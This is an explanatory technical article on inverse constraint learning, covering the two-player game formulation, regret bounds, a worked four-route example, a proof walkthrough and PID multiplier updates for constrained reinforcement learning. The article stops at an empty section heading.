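# Learning shared safety constraints from demonstrations of many tasks: the game formulation and its computational cost

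## The problem: inferring safety rules that experts follow but do not state

A household robot should not break the plates, whether it is making toast, washing the dishes or doing any other job. Its owner would rarely think to say this, since a human helper would take it for granted. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is the problem of inferring such an unstated constraint from demonstrations by experts who obey it. The learner usually knows what reward the experts were pursuing and works out what they must have been avoiding. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), who give the kitchen example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the inference as a game between two algorithms and use demonstrations of many tasks to narrow down the constraint.

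Engineers can write some constraints by hand, such as a single number that limits the torque in a robot's joints. Many everyday rules are harder to write down. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human drivers choose a speed and a gap to the next car that depend on traffic, weather and social norms. Peng and Billard (2024) describe, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, a robot that must reach a target without passing over or too near some cups. The acceptable distance depends on what the obstacle is made of and on the preferences of the person watching.

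### Terms

The usual model of such a robot is a Markov decision process. At each of T time steps, the robot is in a state s (where it stands, what it holds), takes an action a, and moves to a next state whose probability depends only on s and a.

A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. At a full sink, a policy might pick up one plate with probability 0.9 and a stack of plates with probability 0.1. A *reward* r(s, a) scores each step by how much it advances the task, such as 1 for every clean plate that reaches the rack. A *constraint*, or cost function, c(s, a) has the same form but measures harm, such as 1 for every step in which a plate breaks.

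J(π, f) is the expected total of a function f over an episode in which the robot follows π:

J(π, f) = E[ f(s₁, a₁) + f(s₂, a₂) + … + f(s_T, a_T) ].

A robot that racks twelve plates per session and breaks one plate in every ten sessions has J(π, r) = 12 and J(π, c) = 0.1. The *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy visits each state-action pair. If the robot spends five steps per session, on average, scrubbing at the sink, the pair (at the sink, scrub) has occupancy 5. J(π, f) is the sum of ρ(s, a) · f(s, a) over all pairs, so the total reward and the total cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, even when they are complicated functions of the policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), among other works, discounts later steps and rescales the measure into a probability distribution.

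A *constrained decision problem* is to find the policy with the highest J(π, r) among those whose J(π, c) stays within a budget. Constrained reinforcement learning (CRL) methods solve this problem. Suppose carrying plates in stacks racks twelve per session with 0.1 breakages, while carrying them singly racks nine and breaks none. The best policy is to carry them singly if the budget is 0 and in stacks if it is 0.1. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint with a zero budget hard and one with a positive budget soft. A zero budget is a hard constraint only if costs are never negative. Kim and colleagues let costs range from −1 to 1, so a negative cost in one place can offset a positive cost elsewhere, and a zero budget limits only the expected total.

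*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal, as when a passenger sees a driver take the coast road every day and concludes that the driver values the view. More than one reward always fits the behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any driver.

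In game theory, a *zero-sum game* is one in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in a penalty shoot-out between kicker and goalkeeper. In online learning, *regret* measures how much worse a sequence of choices turned out than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Suppose a commuter switches between two roads for ten days and spends 320 minutes driving. If the better road alone would have taken 300 minutes, the regret is 20 minutes, or 2 minutes a day. A method of choosing is *no-regret* if its average regret per choice shrinks to zero as the number of choices grows.

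### What goes in and what comes out

An ICL method takes three inputs:

- the reward of each task;
- trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an expert on that task;
- a class of candidate constraints, which Kim and colleagues assume to contain the true one, c*.

The method also needs the environment, or a simulator of it, for trying out policies. It outputs one constraint c from the class. A planner can then combine c with the reward of a new task to search for a policy that does the task safely.

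The methods make the substantive assumption that the reward is known. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that many pairs of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations equally well, so a learner who knows neither has little basis for choosing among them. Anwar and colleagues argue that the assumption is also practical, because most instructions have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and the "do this" part is often easy to encode. Peng and Billard suggest that in robotics this part may be no more than the shortest path or the shortest time to a goal.

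IRL already infers what an expert wants, so it could represent a safety rule as a penalty in the reward. However, a penalty carries over to a new task only if it happens to be large enough for the new rewards. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example. The shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the second-shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert takes the second. A rule forbidding the state explains this choice, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, since 8.5 is less than 9. In a new environment where the second path earns only 8, an agent with the constraint still takes that path. An agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, through the state the expert avoided, because 8.5 is more than 8.

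### Reading a rule from forgone reward

ICL infers that if a reward-maximiser would do something and the expert does not, it is probably forbidden. Anwar and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. The lower of two bridges is quicker, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower. The simulator does not include the lion, so an agent trained there on reward alone takes the lower bridge. A learner that compares this agent with the expert can tell that the expert gave up reward for some reason, and can avoid the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

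*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gave an early, exact version of this inference. If a demonstration is the best safe trajectory for its task, any better trajectory that has the same start and goal and respects the known limits on motion must break the unknown rule somewhere. If the expert may fall short of the best by some known margin, only trajectories that beat the demonstration by more than that margin count as evidence, and Peng and Billard filter their trajectories this way. Kim and colleagues conclude only that behaviour that outperforms the demonstration is *likely* to be forbidden, but they assume only that the expert is safe, not optimal.

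*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still uses this idea. The method fits a model of the robot's motion to safe demonstrations, then uses the model to generate nearby behaviour with higher reward. It treats that behaviour as synthetic examples of what the rule forbids, so no robot has to behave unsafely.

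Demonstrations from a perfect expert still leave the rule uncertain in two ways. A trajectory that earns more reward than the expert's must break the rule at some step, but the reward does not show which one. Demonstrations also provide no evidence of a rule that the expert had no reason to break. In a nine-by-nine grid world that Scobee and Sastry built, the true rules banned one diagonal move that led away from the goal. Their method never found this rule, because an agent without it would hardly ever have made the move either.

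### Why the demonstrations leave the rule open

ICL is ill-posed because many constraints fit the same data. Kim and colleagues observe that demonstrations alone cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only on states no expert visits. Knowing the reward helps in some cases, since an expert who passes up a higher-reward shortcut suggests that the shortcut is forbidden. It doesn't help with states the expert had no reason to visit. For example, the kitchen robot's teacher never opens the cupboard under the sink while making toast, which could equally be because a rule forbids it or because nothing in the cupboard helps to make toast.

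Liu and colleagues illustrate the same point in their survey with a single path around a blocked middle row. A constraint on the middle row alone explains the detour, but so do larger constraints that also forbid rows above or below, which the expert had no reason to enter. A common response is to choose the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behavior, which here is the one on the middle row alone. This preference for small constraints is an assumption about what rules tend to look like and does not come from the data.

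An inferred constraint that forbids too much is hard to notice. Even a constraint that bans everything except what the expert did lets the learner copy the expert perfectly on the demonstrated task. The harm appears with a new reward, when the constraint stops a robot from opening a harmless cupboard because the expert never opened one in the demonstrations.

### How maximum likelihood can forbid too much

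Scobee and Sastry were the first to turn constraint inference into a likelihood problem, and their formula shows where the pull towards over-strict rules comes from. They assume that an expert chooses a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R(ξ) is its total reward, and never chooses a forbidden one. For a set C of forbidden state-action pairs that no demonstration violates, the probability of n independent demonstrations is

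P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) · … · exp(R(ξₙ)) / Z(C)ⁿ,

where Z(C) adds up exp(R(ξ)) over every trajectory that C still allows. The rewards and the demonstrations are fixed, so C affects only Z(C). Every additional trajectory that C rules out makes Z(C) smaller and the demonstrations more probable.

In the lion example, suppose the lower bridge is worth 2, the upper bridge 1, and a long, harmless detour 0 (the numbers are invented). With nothing forbidden, the model gives the expert's choice of the upper bridge a probability of 24%. Forbidding the lower bridge, which is the correct inference, raises this to 73%. Forbidding the detour as well raises it to 100%, although the expert's behaviour contains no good evidence against the detour.

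Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as the constraint, the optimum always bans every pair that the demonstrations do not contain. They discuss restricting the candidates to a library of plausible rules and penalising large constraints, and settle on a greedy search. The search starts with nothing forbidden, repeatedly forbids the one state, action or feature that removes the most probability from undemonstrated trajectories, and stops when a further addition improves the fit by less than a threshold. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method detected the obstacle but also marked three spurious cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have added more spurious cells.

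Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states and actions, where the candidate constraints can't be listed one by one. They train a neural network to give each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and multiply these values along a trajectory. Training raises the values on expert trajectories and lowers them on trajectories from the current policy, while an extra term pushes all values towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. The extra term seems to have worked in their experiments. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two different robots, which then reached expert-level reward. Constraints from two simpler baselines also prevented every violation, but the robots that obeyed them earned less reward than robots that ignored the rules. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that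 the baselines forbade too much.

Later researchers have criticized the objective itself. Peng and Billard argue that it treats every state the current policy visits as infeasible, including those the expert also visits, so training gets conflicting labels for the shared states and can end up labelling safe, demonstrated states unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to multiplying the values of a trajectory's steps. One unfamiliar step with a value of 0.05 lowers the whole trajectory's value to 0.05 or less, even if every other step is ordinary, which can make the agent very cautious.

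More recent results suggest that guards reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, ran a greedy likelihood search on a small grid with two kinds of expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither was allowed to enter water. The method found the water tiles but also banned some ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, an average of 87% of the tiles it banned were actually off limits. It wrongly banned tiles most often when it had only one demonstration.

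Replacing the likelihood with a game does not solve this problem by itself either. Kim and colleagues point out that if the learner's policy keeps some randomness, as is common practice, it puts a little probability on every reachable state. The algorithm that proposes constraints is then rewarded for forbidding every state the expert did not visit. They attribute this to one task showing too little of the environment, so they require a single constraint that fits experts on many different tasks.

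### Four routes

A small example makes it possible to follow the method by hand. A robot must choose one of four routes, A, B, C or D. Only A is forbidden, so c* assigns a cost of 1 to A and 0 to the others, and the budget is 0. The candidate constraints are sets of forbidden routes, from the empty set to all four, which makes 16. There are three tasks, with these rewards:

| Task | A | B | C | D | Expert takes |
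|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | B |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | C |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | D |

Each expert knows the rule and takes the best route it allows. An episode consists of a single choice, so T = 1 and the occupancy measure is the probability of each route. On task 1, a policy that takes A and B with equal probability earns J(π, r) = 0.9, but its expected cost, J(π, c*) = 0.5, is over the budget. The learner knows the rewards and the experts' choices but not c*.

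## Writing constraint inference as a game between two players

A learner that does not know c* cannot check directly whether a policy is safe. It can check a stronger condition: whether the policy costs no more than the expert's under every constraint that might be c*. Kim and colleagues build their game from this condition. Let F be the class of candidate constraints and π_E the expert's policy. The learner looks for the policy π that

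maximises J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every c in F.

Since c* is in F, any policy that meets the condition is at least as safe as the expert under the true rule. The expert's policy also meets the condition, so the highest-reward policy that meets it earns at least as much reward as the expert. Both statements hold even if the expert is not optimal.

### From the condition to the game

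The condition has one inequality for each candidate. They all hold if the worst of them holds, so one inequality is enough: the maximum over c of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) must be at most 0. The usual way to handle such an inequality is to charge a price λ ≥ 0 for breaking it, which gives the Lagrangian:

min over π, max over λ ≥ 0 of: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) + λ · max over c of [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)].

The first difference is the learner's shortfall in reward. If π has a higher constraint cost than the expert under even one candidate, the bracket is positive and a large λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily large. The learner, which minimises the expression, therefore avoids such policies. For any other policy, the opponent can do no better than add nothing.

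Because λ is never negative, the maximum over c can move to the front. J is linear in the function it totals, so the reward and cost terms then combine into J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc). The last step is to swap the order of the players:

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of: J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

Swapping a minimum and a maximum can change the value of a game, but it does not do so here. Occupancy measures form a convex, compact set, and the expression is linear in them. It is also linear in the product λc, and these products form a convex set if F is convex. A standard minimax theorem then applies. (A set is convex if it contains every average of its members, and a set of finite-dimensional vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary.)

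For a fixed c, the remaining optimisation (max over λ, min over π) is a CRL problem with a budget of J(π_E, c). The game therefore has a constraint player, who proposes c, and a policy player, who solves the resulting CRL problem. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, write the same game as an outer and an inner optimisation problem. They also cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, who observe that a wide variety of ICL algorithms can be seen as solving this game.

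Qadri and colleagues use a fixed budget for simplicity, whereas Kim and colleagues set the single-task budget to the expert's own cost under c, which keeps the expert within budget whatever c the constraint player proposes. If the constraint player assigns a cost of 1 to route B on task 1, the expert's cost is 1 and so is the budget. Under a fixed budget of 0, the same proposal would put the expert over budget.

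### Matching the expert and being no worse

The game adapts one that researchers use for imitation, where the learner does not know the reward. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe many imitation methods as *moment matching*. A moment is the expected total J(π, f) of some function f. If the learner matches the expert's moments for every f in a class that contains the true reward, it earns what the expert earns, whatever that reward is. An opponent, the discriminator, looks for the function on which the two differ most:

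min over π, max over f of: J(π, f) − J(π_E, f).

Swamy and colleagues assume that whenever the class contains f, it also contains −f. A learner that does no worse than the expert on both must match the expert exactly on f. Constraints lack this symmetry, since the negative of "don't break plates" would favour breaking them. ICL therefore requires only that the learner violate the constraints no more than the expert does, so the learner can break fewer plates.

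How much freedom this gives the learner depends on F. Suppose F is large enough to contain, for every state-action pair, the constraint that forbids only that pair. On a single task, the learner then cannot visit any pair more often than the expert does. Both make T visits per episode, so the learner cannot visit any pair less often either, and it has to copy the expert's occupancy measure. This happens in the four-route example, where the 16 candidates include {A}, {C} and {D}, so only route B passes on task 1. If the only candidates were {A} and the empty set, routes B, C and D would all pass.

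The 2021 framework also explains why errors in this game grow linearly with the length of the episode, T, rather than quadratically. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, an expert walks along a cliff and never steps off, while a learner steps off at the first step with probability εT and otherwise acts perfectly. A discriminator that compares actions only in states the expert visited measures one error of size εT in T steps, an average of ε. But a learner that steps off stays at the bottom for the rest of the episode, so its expected loss is about εT². A discriminator that uses the learner's own trajectories also counts every later step at the bottom, so an average error of ε means a loss of order εT at most. The ICL game compares whole trajectories and so gets the smaller bound, but the learner must try out each new policy in the environment or a simulator.

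### Which player learns and which responds

Suppose each player plays the best response to the other's last move. On task 1, the policy player starts with A, and the constraint player forbids A. The policy player then switches to B, as the expert did. The learner and the expert now have the same cost under every constraint, so all 16 candidates tie. If the constraint player breaks ties in favour of small sets, it goes back to forbidding nothing, the policy player returns to A, and the cycle repeats forever.

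Giving one player a memory solves this. Freund and Schapire showed in the 1990s that if one player uses a no-regret algorithm and the other best-responds, their average play approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) uses a version in which the average play is off by at most the sum of the two players' errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) applies the same technique to reinforcement learning with known constraints.

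Swamy and colleagues call the scheme *primal* if the policy player uses a no-regret algorithm and the discriminator best-responds, and *dual* if the roles are reversed. A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), classifies most IRL algorithms as dual, including the widely used maximum-entropy method.

Kim and colleagues use the dual scheme, which suits ICL well. The constraint player's payoff is linear in c, so standard online-learning algorithms can handle it, and existing solvers can compute the policy player's best response, which is a CRL problem. The primal scheme would need a no-regret algorithm over policies, which Swamy and colleagues consider a challenge when the game compares whole trajectories. Also, a constraint player that responds only to the current policy may stop forbidding a behavior once the policy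 stops doing it, but ICL needs a constraint that works on later tasks.

The dual scheme has a weakness too, because the policy can change abruptly whenever the constraint changes. In imitation learning, Swamy and colleagues stabilize the policy by adding a bonus for its entropy (randomness). In ICL, this bonus has a side effect, which the four-route example below illustrates.

### The constraint update and the number of rounds

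Let πᵢ be the policy player's answer to cᵢ in round i. The constraint player's payoff for a candidate c is

ℓᵢ(c) = [J(πᵢ, c) − J(π_E, c)] / T,

the learner's extra cost per time step compared with the expert. (Kim and colleagues call this a loss, although the constraint player wants it to be large.) Any no-regret algorithm will do for choosing the next constraint. Their example is *follow the regularised leader* (FTRL):

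cᵢ₊₁ = the c in F that maximises ℓ₁(c) + ℓ₂(c) + … + ℓᵢ(c) − R(c).

The sum covers all past policies, so catching a violation in round 1 still counts in a constraint's favor in later rounds. R is a strongly convex function, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. A common choice is a multiple of the sum of squared costs. R keeps the constraint from changing sharply in response to the latest policy.

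After N rounds, the constraint player's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed constraint minus the total it actually received:

Reg(N) = max over c in F of [ℓ₁(c) + … + ℓ_N(c)] − [ℓ₁(c₁) + … + ℓ_N(c_N)].

Write ε̄ for the average regret, Reg(N)/N. Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), proves that Reg(N) is at most 2DG√(2N) if R has the right weight. D² is the largest difference in R between two members of F, and G bounds the size of the payoff's gradient, measured relative to the curvature of R. Dividing by N shows that ε̄ falls to ε or below once

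N ≥ 8D²G²/ε².

The number of rounds is therefore of order 1/ε², and halving the error takes four times as many.

*Computing Optimal Regularizers for Online Linear Optimization* (2024) notes that every strongly convex regulariser R gives regret of order √N, but the constant can vary significantly with the choice of R. For a finite list of candidates, methods that put a weight on each one do well. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) reports a bound of order log(m + n)/ε² rounds for a game in which the players have m and n options, so doubling the list adds little to this bound. The dependence on ε is harder to improve. Orabona's textbook, *Online Learning* (2019), shows that for any algorithm some sequence of payoffs forces regret of order √N. A run of ICL may need far fewer rounds than this worst case, because the policy player is trying to earn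 reward, not to cause regret.

The error ε is a cost per time step. If the total excess cost over an episode of T steps should be at most Δ, then ε must be Δ/T and N is of order T²/Δ². For an episode of 1,000 steps and a permitted excess of 10, ε is 0.01 and 1/ε² is 10,000, before any constants.

### Task 1, round by round

The 16 candidate sets do not form a convex class, because the midpoint between forbidding A and forbidding nothing is a cost of 0.5 on A, which is not one of the 16. The constraint player can therefore give each route any cost from 0 to 1. If R(c) is the sum of the four squared costs, the FTRL update sets each route's cost to half of how much more often the learner has taken it than the expert, summed over the rounds so far. Negative results become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

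| Round | Costs of A, B, C, D | Learner takes | Running totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | A | +1, −1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | B | +1, −1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | B | +1, −1, 0, 0 |

In round 1, nothing has a cost and the learner takes the best route, A. In round 2, the expert's cost is 0, so the budget is 0 and taking A with any positive probability would exceed it. The learner therefore takes B. From then on it behaves like the expert, the totals stop changing, and the game has converged. The cost of A is 0.5 instead of the true 1, but with a budget of 0 any positive cost forbids the route.

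The constraint player's regret is 1 in the first round and 0 in the others, so ε̄ = 1/N, which falls to 0.1 after ten rounds. Hazan's bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only after 3,200 rounds. In that bound, D² = 4 because R runs from 0 to 4. The payoff's gradient has a squared length of at most 2, and dividing by the curvature of R (a second derivative of 2 in each cost) gives G² = 1.

The game arrived at the right constraint partly by luck. After round 1, {A}, {A, C}, {A, D} and {A, C, D} all have a payoff of 1, and each would have led the learner to B. The regulariser broke the tie in favour of {A} because it penalises larger costs.

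### What an exploring learner does to the constraint

The over-strict constraints that Kim and colleagues trace to randomness in the learner's policy also appear in the four-route game. With an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no constraint yet, the learner takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
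| Expert | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | +0.35 | −0.72 | +0.21 | +0.16 |

Forbidding A alone now has a payoff of 0.35, and forbidding A, C and D has 0.72, so the two no longer tie and the over-strict constraint clearly wins. The regulariser no longer helps, because it shrinks the costs of C and D without making them 0. The update gives A, C and D costs of about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.08, and a budget of 0 forbids all three.

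The constraint looks correct on task 1, where the learner now takes B every time and earns as much as the expert. On task 2, the same constraint would limit the learner to route B, which has a reward of 0.6, although C is safe and worth 1.0. An extra penalty of, say, 0.25 per unit of cost would have removed C and D from the constraint and kept A, but a designer who didn't already know the answer would have no good way to choose that number. The learner took C 21% of the time because of its exploration bonus, and those visits count the same in the payoff as visits it made to A for reward.

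### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Kim and colleagues concerns one task, N rounds, and average regret ε̄. It assumes that c* is in F, that the policy player solves each CRL problem exactly, and that the learner knows the expert's expected costs exactly and does not have to estimate them from a few demonstrations. Then at least one of the constraints c₁, …, c_N has the following property. The best policy π under that constraint, with the expert's cost as the budget, satisfies

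J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r).

The learner earns at least the expert's reward, and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. The proof takes six short steps.

1. *Reward.* In round i, the budget is J(π_E, cᵢ), so the expert's policy is within budget. Since πᵢ is the best policy within budget, J(πᵢ, r) ≥ J(π_E, r). This holds in every round.
2. *Regret.* Let ĉ be the best fixed constraint in hindsight. By the definition of regret, the average of ℓᵢ(ĉ) over the N rounds equals ε̄ plus the average of ℓᵢ(cᵢ).
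3. *The true constraint.* Since c* is in F, its average payoff is no higher than that of ĉ. The average of ℓᵢ(c*) is therefore at most ε̄ plus the average of ℓᵢ(cᵢ).
4. *The budget.* The policy πᵢ keeps to its budget, so J(πᵢ, cᵢ) ≤ J(π_E, cᵢ) and ℓᵢ(cᵢ) ≤ 0. Dropping these terms leaves the average of ℓᵢ(c*) at most ε̄.
5. *Units.* Multiplying by T turns cost per step into cost per episode: the average of J(πᵢ, c*) − J(π_E, c*) over the N rounds is at most ε̄T.
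6. *One good round.* At least one number in a list is no larger than the average. For that round, the cost bound holds, and step 1 already gives the reward bound.

The four-route game without exploration meets the bound exactly. The learner breaks the true rule once in N rounds, so its average excess is 1/N, which equals ε̄T.

The last displayed inequality in the paper's single-task proof has a reversed sign. It bounds the average of J(π_E, c*) − J(πᵢ, c*), which is how much safer the learner is than the expert, so an unsafe policy would easily satisfy it. The terms should be in the order used in step 5, as they are in the paper's proof for many tasks.

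The paper also uses T for both the number of time steps in an episode (in the payoff ℓᵢ and the bound ε̄T) and the number of rounds (in the definition of regret and the statement that Reg(T)/T goes to 0). Treating these as the same number would give ε̄T = Reg(T), which can grow with the number of rounds. If N is the number of rounds and T is the episode length, the bound is T · Reg(N)/N, which goes to 0 as N grows with T fixed.

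The CRL solver doesn't have to be exact, because step 1 only needs a policy that earns at least the expert's reward. If the solver exceeds its budget by up to ξ per episode, step 4 leaves an extra ξ/T and the final bound becomes ε̄T + ξ. Swamy and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in their 2023 paper, in which the responding player only has to do as well as the expert and any shortfall adds directly to the bound.

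### Which constraint to keep

The theorem guarantees that a good constraint exists among the N but does not identify it. Kim and colleagues return the one that does best on validation data, but such data cannot measure the true excess cost because c* is unknown. A user can compute the largest excess over all candidates in F, which is at least as large as the true one. If it is small for some πᵢ, that policy is acceptable. But each of the N policies could badly violate a different candidate, so the largest excess could be high for every policy even though each candidate's average excess across the policies is low.

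The robot can avoid the choice by picking one of the N policies at random before each episode. The expected cost of this mixture is the average in step 5, so the bound holds for it. Swamy and colleagues state their 2023 guarantees for dual algorithms in this form. But the mixture still includes the early policies, so after ten rounds of the four-route game, it takes the forbidden route in one episode out of ten. It is also a policy for the old task and doesn't supply a constraint for a new one.

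The last constraint is also not always the best. Suppose the task 1 expert is safe but careless and takes C, worth 0.5, instead of B, worth 0.8. In the first two rounds, as before, the learner takes A, the constraint player forbids A, and the learner moves to B. That policy is safe and better than the expert's. But the learner now takes B more often than the expert does, so the constraint player forbids B as well, and from round 3 the learner takes C. The constraints from rounds 2 and 3 both satisfy the theorem, but only the one from round 2 is correct.

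### Recovering c* and the need for a convex class

The theorem compares policies on one task and does not guarantee that any of the constraints is close to c*. On task 1, the constraint {A, C, D} satisfies the theorem with no error, since the learner takes B, breaks no rule and earns the expert's reward. Kim and colleagues accept this, arguing that exact recovery needs strong assumptions, and look for a constraint that separates the expert from policies with higher reward. Such a constraint is enough for a robot that will only repeat the demonstrated task, but that robot could copy the expert without learning a constraint.

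None of the six steps in the proof uses convexity, so the bound ε̄T holds for any class that contains c*. If the class is also convex and compact, there is an algorithm that makes ε̄ go to 0. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of a third network of that size. Kim and colleagues nevertheless use networks in their experiments and train them by gradient descent, which may not find the maximum that the FTRL update requires.

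*Follow the perturbed leader*, an online-learning algorithm described in Hazan's textbook, adds random noise to the past payoffs and then picks the best candidate. For linear payoffs such as these, its regret is still of order √N even if the class is not convex. But it requires an exact maximum over the class in every round, and no known training method guarantees one for a neural network. With networks, ε̄ may therefore not become small in a given run, and the 1/ε² rule for the number of rounds no longer applies.

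## Running the game on one task: the policy solver, the constraint update and the checks

The theorem behind the game assumes a solver that finds the best policy within the budget and an update that finds the best constraint in the class. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues approximate both by gradient descent. A round then has five steps:

1. Average the cost of the expert's demonstrations under the current constraint, and set the budget from it.
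2. Initialise the policy by training it to imitate the demonstrations.
3. Train the policy to earn as much reward as it can within the budget.
4. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
5. Refit the constraint, so that it is high where the learner goes and low where the expert goes.

After N rounds, the user keeps one of the N constraints.

### Solving for a policy within the budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a reward and cannot handle a budget directly. The multiplier loop gets around this by training the policy on r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost. It starts with λ = 0, measures the cost of the resulting policy, and adjusts λ:

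λ ← max(0, λ + η · [J(π, c) − b]),

where b is the budget and η a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. After M updates, the loop returns a mixture that picks one of the M policies at random.

The four-route example shows why a mixture is needed. Suppose route A has a cost of 1 on task 1 and the budget is 0.5, so the robot may take A on half its trips. A earns 0.2 more than B, so the best policy is always A if λ is below 0.2 and always B if λ is above it. With η = 0.12, λ climbs from 0 to 0.24 in four updates and then alternates between 0.18 and 0.24 forever, so the policy alternates between A and B. The right answer is to take each route half the time, and the mixture gets close to this. After M updates, its average excess cost is at most λ/(ηM), where λ is the latest value, because each unit of excess raises λ by η. After 20 updates,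 this bound is 0.24/(0.12 × 20) = 0.1.

Training a new neural network policy to convergence for every value of λ would be slow, so implementations usually keep one policy, improve it a little, update λ and repeat. Kim and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

### Why the multiplier oscillates, and the PID correction

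*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the oscillation to how the multiplier λ is computed. λ is a running sum of past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. It keeps growing while the cost is over budget, even if the cost has started to fall. λ therefore lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost and peaks only when the cost gets back to the budget. By then λ is too large, so the cost drops well below the budget, λ shrinks, and the cost overshoots again.

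The same thing can be seen in the equations. Let θ be the policy's parameters, f(θ) the negative of its reward and g(θ) its excess cost. If θ follows the gradient and λ grows at the rate αg, then

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0,

where A combines the curvatures of f and λg. This is the equation of a weight on a spring: the last term pulls the policy towards the budget, and A acts as friction. With too little friction, the policy swings back and forth. If λ also responds to the rate at which g changes, with strength β, the friction becomes A + β∇g∇gᵀ. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only help to damp the swings.

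Solving for the best λ at each step would not help. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy the best λ is always zero if the policy is under budget and the largest allowed value if it is over.

The PID method (for proportional, integral and derivative) computes λ from three quantities:

- e = J(π, c) − b, the current excess;
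- I ← max(0, I + e), the running sum;
- D = max(0, J(π, c) − the previous J(π, c)), the latest rise in cost.

The update then sets λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D). The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately and stops when the violation ends. The derivative term can act before the cost reaches the budget, and it ignores falling costs, so it doesn't hold back an improvement. The integral term is still necessary because without it a small violation could persist indefinitely. Setting K_P and K_D to zero reduces the update to the one in the plain loop.

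Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. A large K_I also removed the swings without the other terms, but the robots earned less reward. The multiplier jumped between extremes, so some updates trained the policy almost entirely on reward and others almost entirely on cost. With a proportional term, a four-legged robot kept its cost steady and its reward high for K_I from about 0.0001 to 0.1.

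Kim and colleagues chose PID for its relative simplicity, with K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1. The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are ten times as large, the right λ and the right gains are also ten times as large. In the constraint game, the constraint also changes every round, and if its values halve, the right λ doubles. Stooke and colleagues deal with differences in scale by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, which made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

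Researchers are still working on the instability of multiplier updates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as widely recognised even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes the plain and PID updates as special cases. Yu and colleagues add terms to the multiplier's objective so that the multiplier's best value changes smoothly, and they find that value with a search that needs no step size.

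### Fitting the constraint by regression

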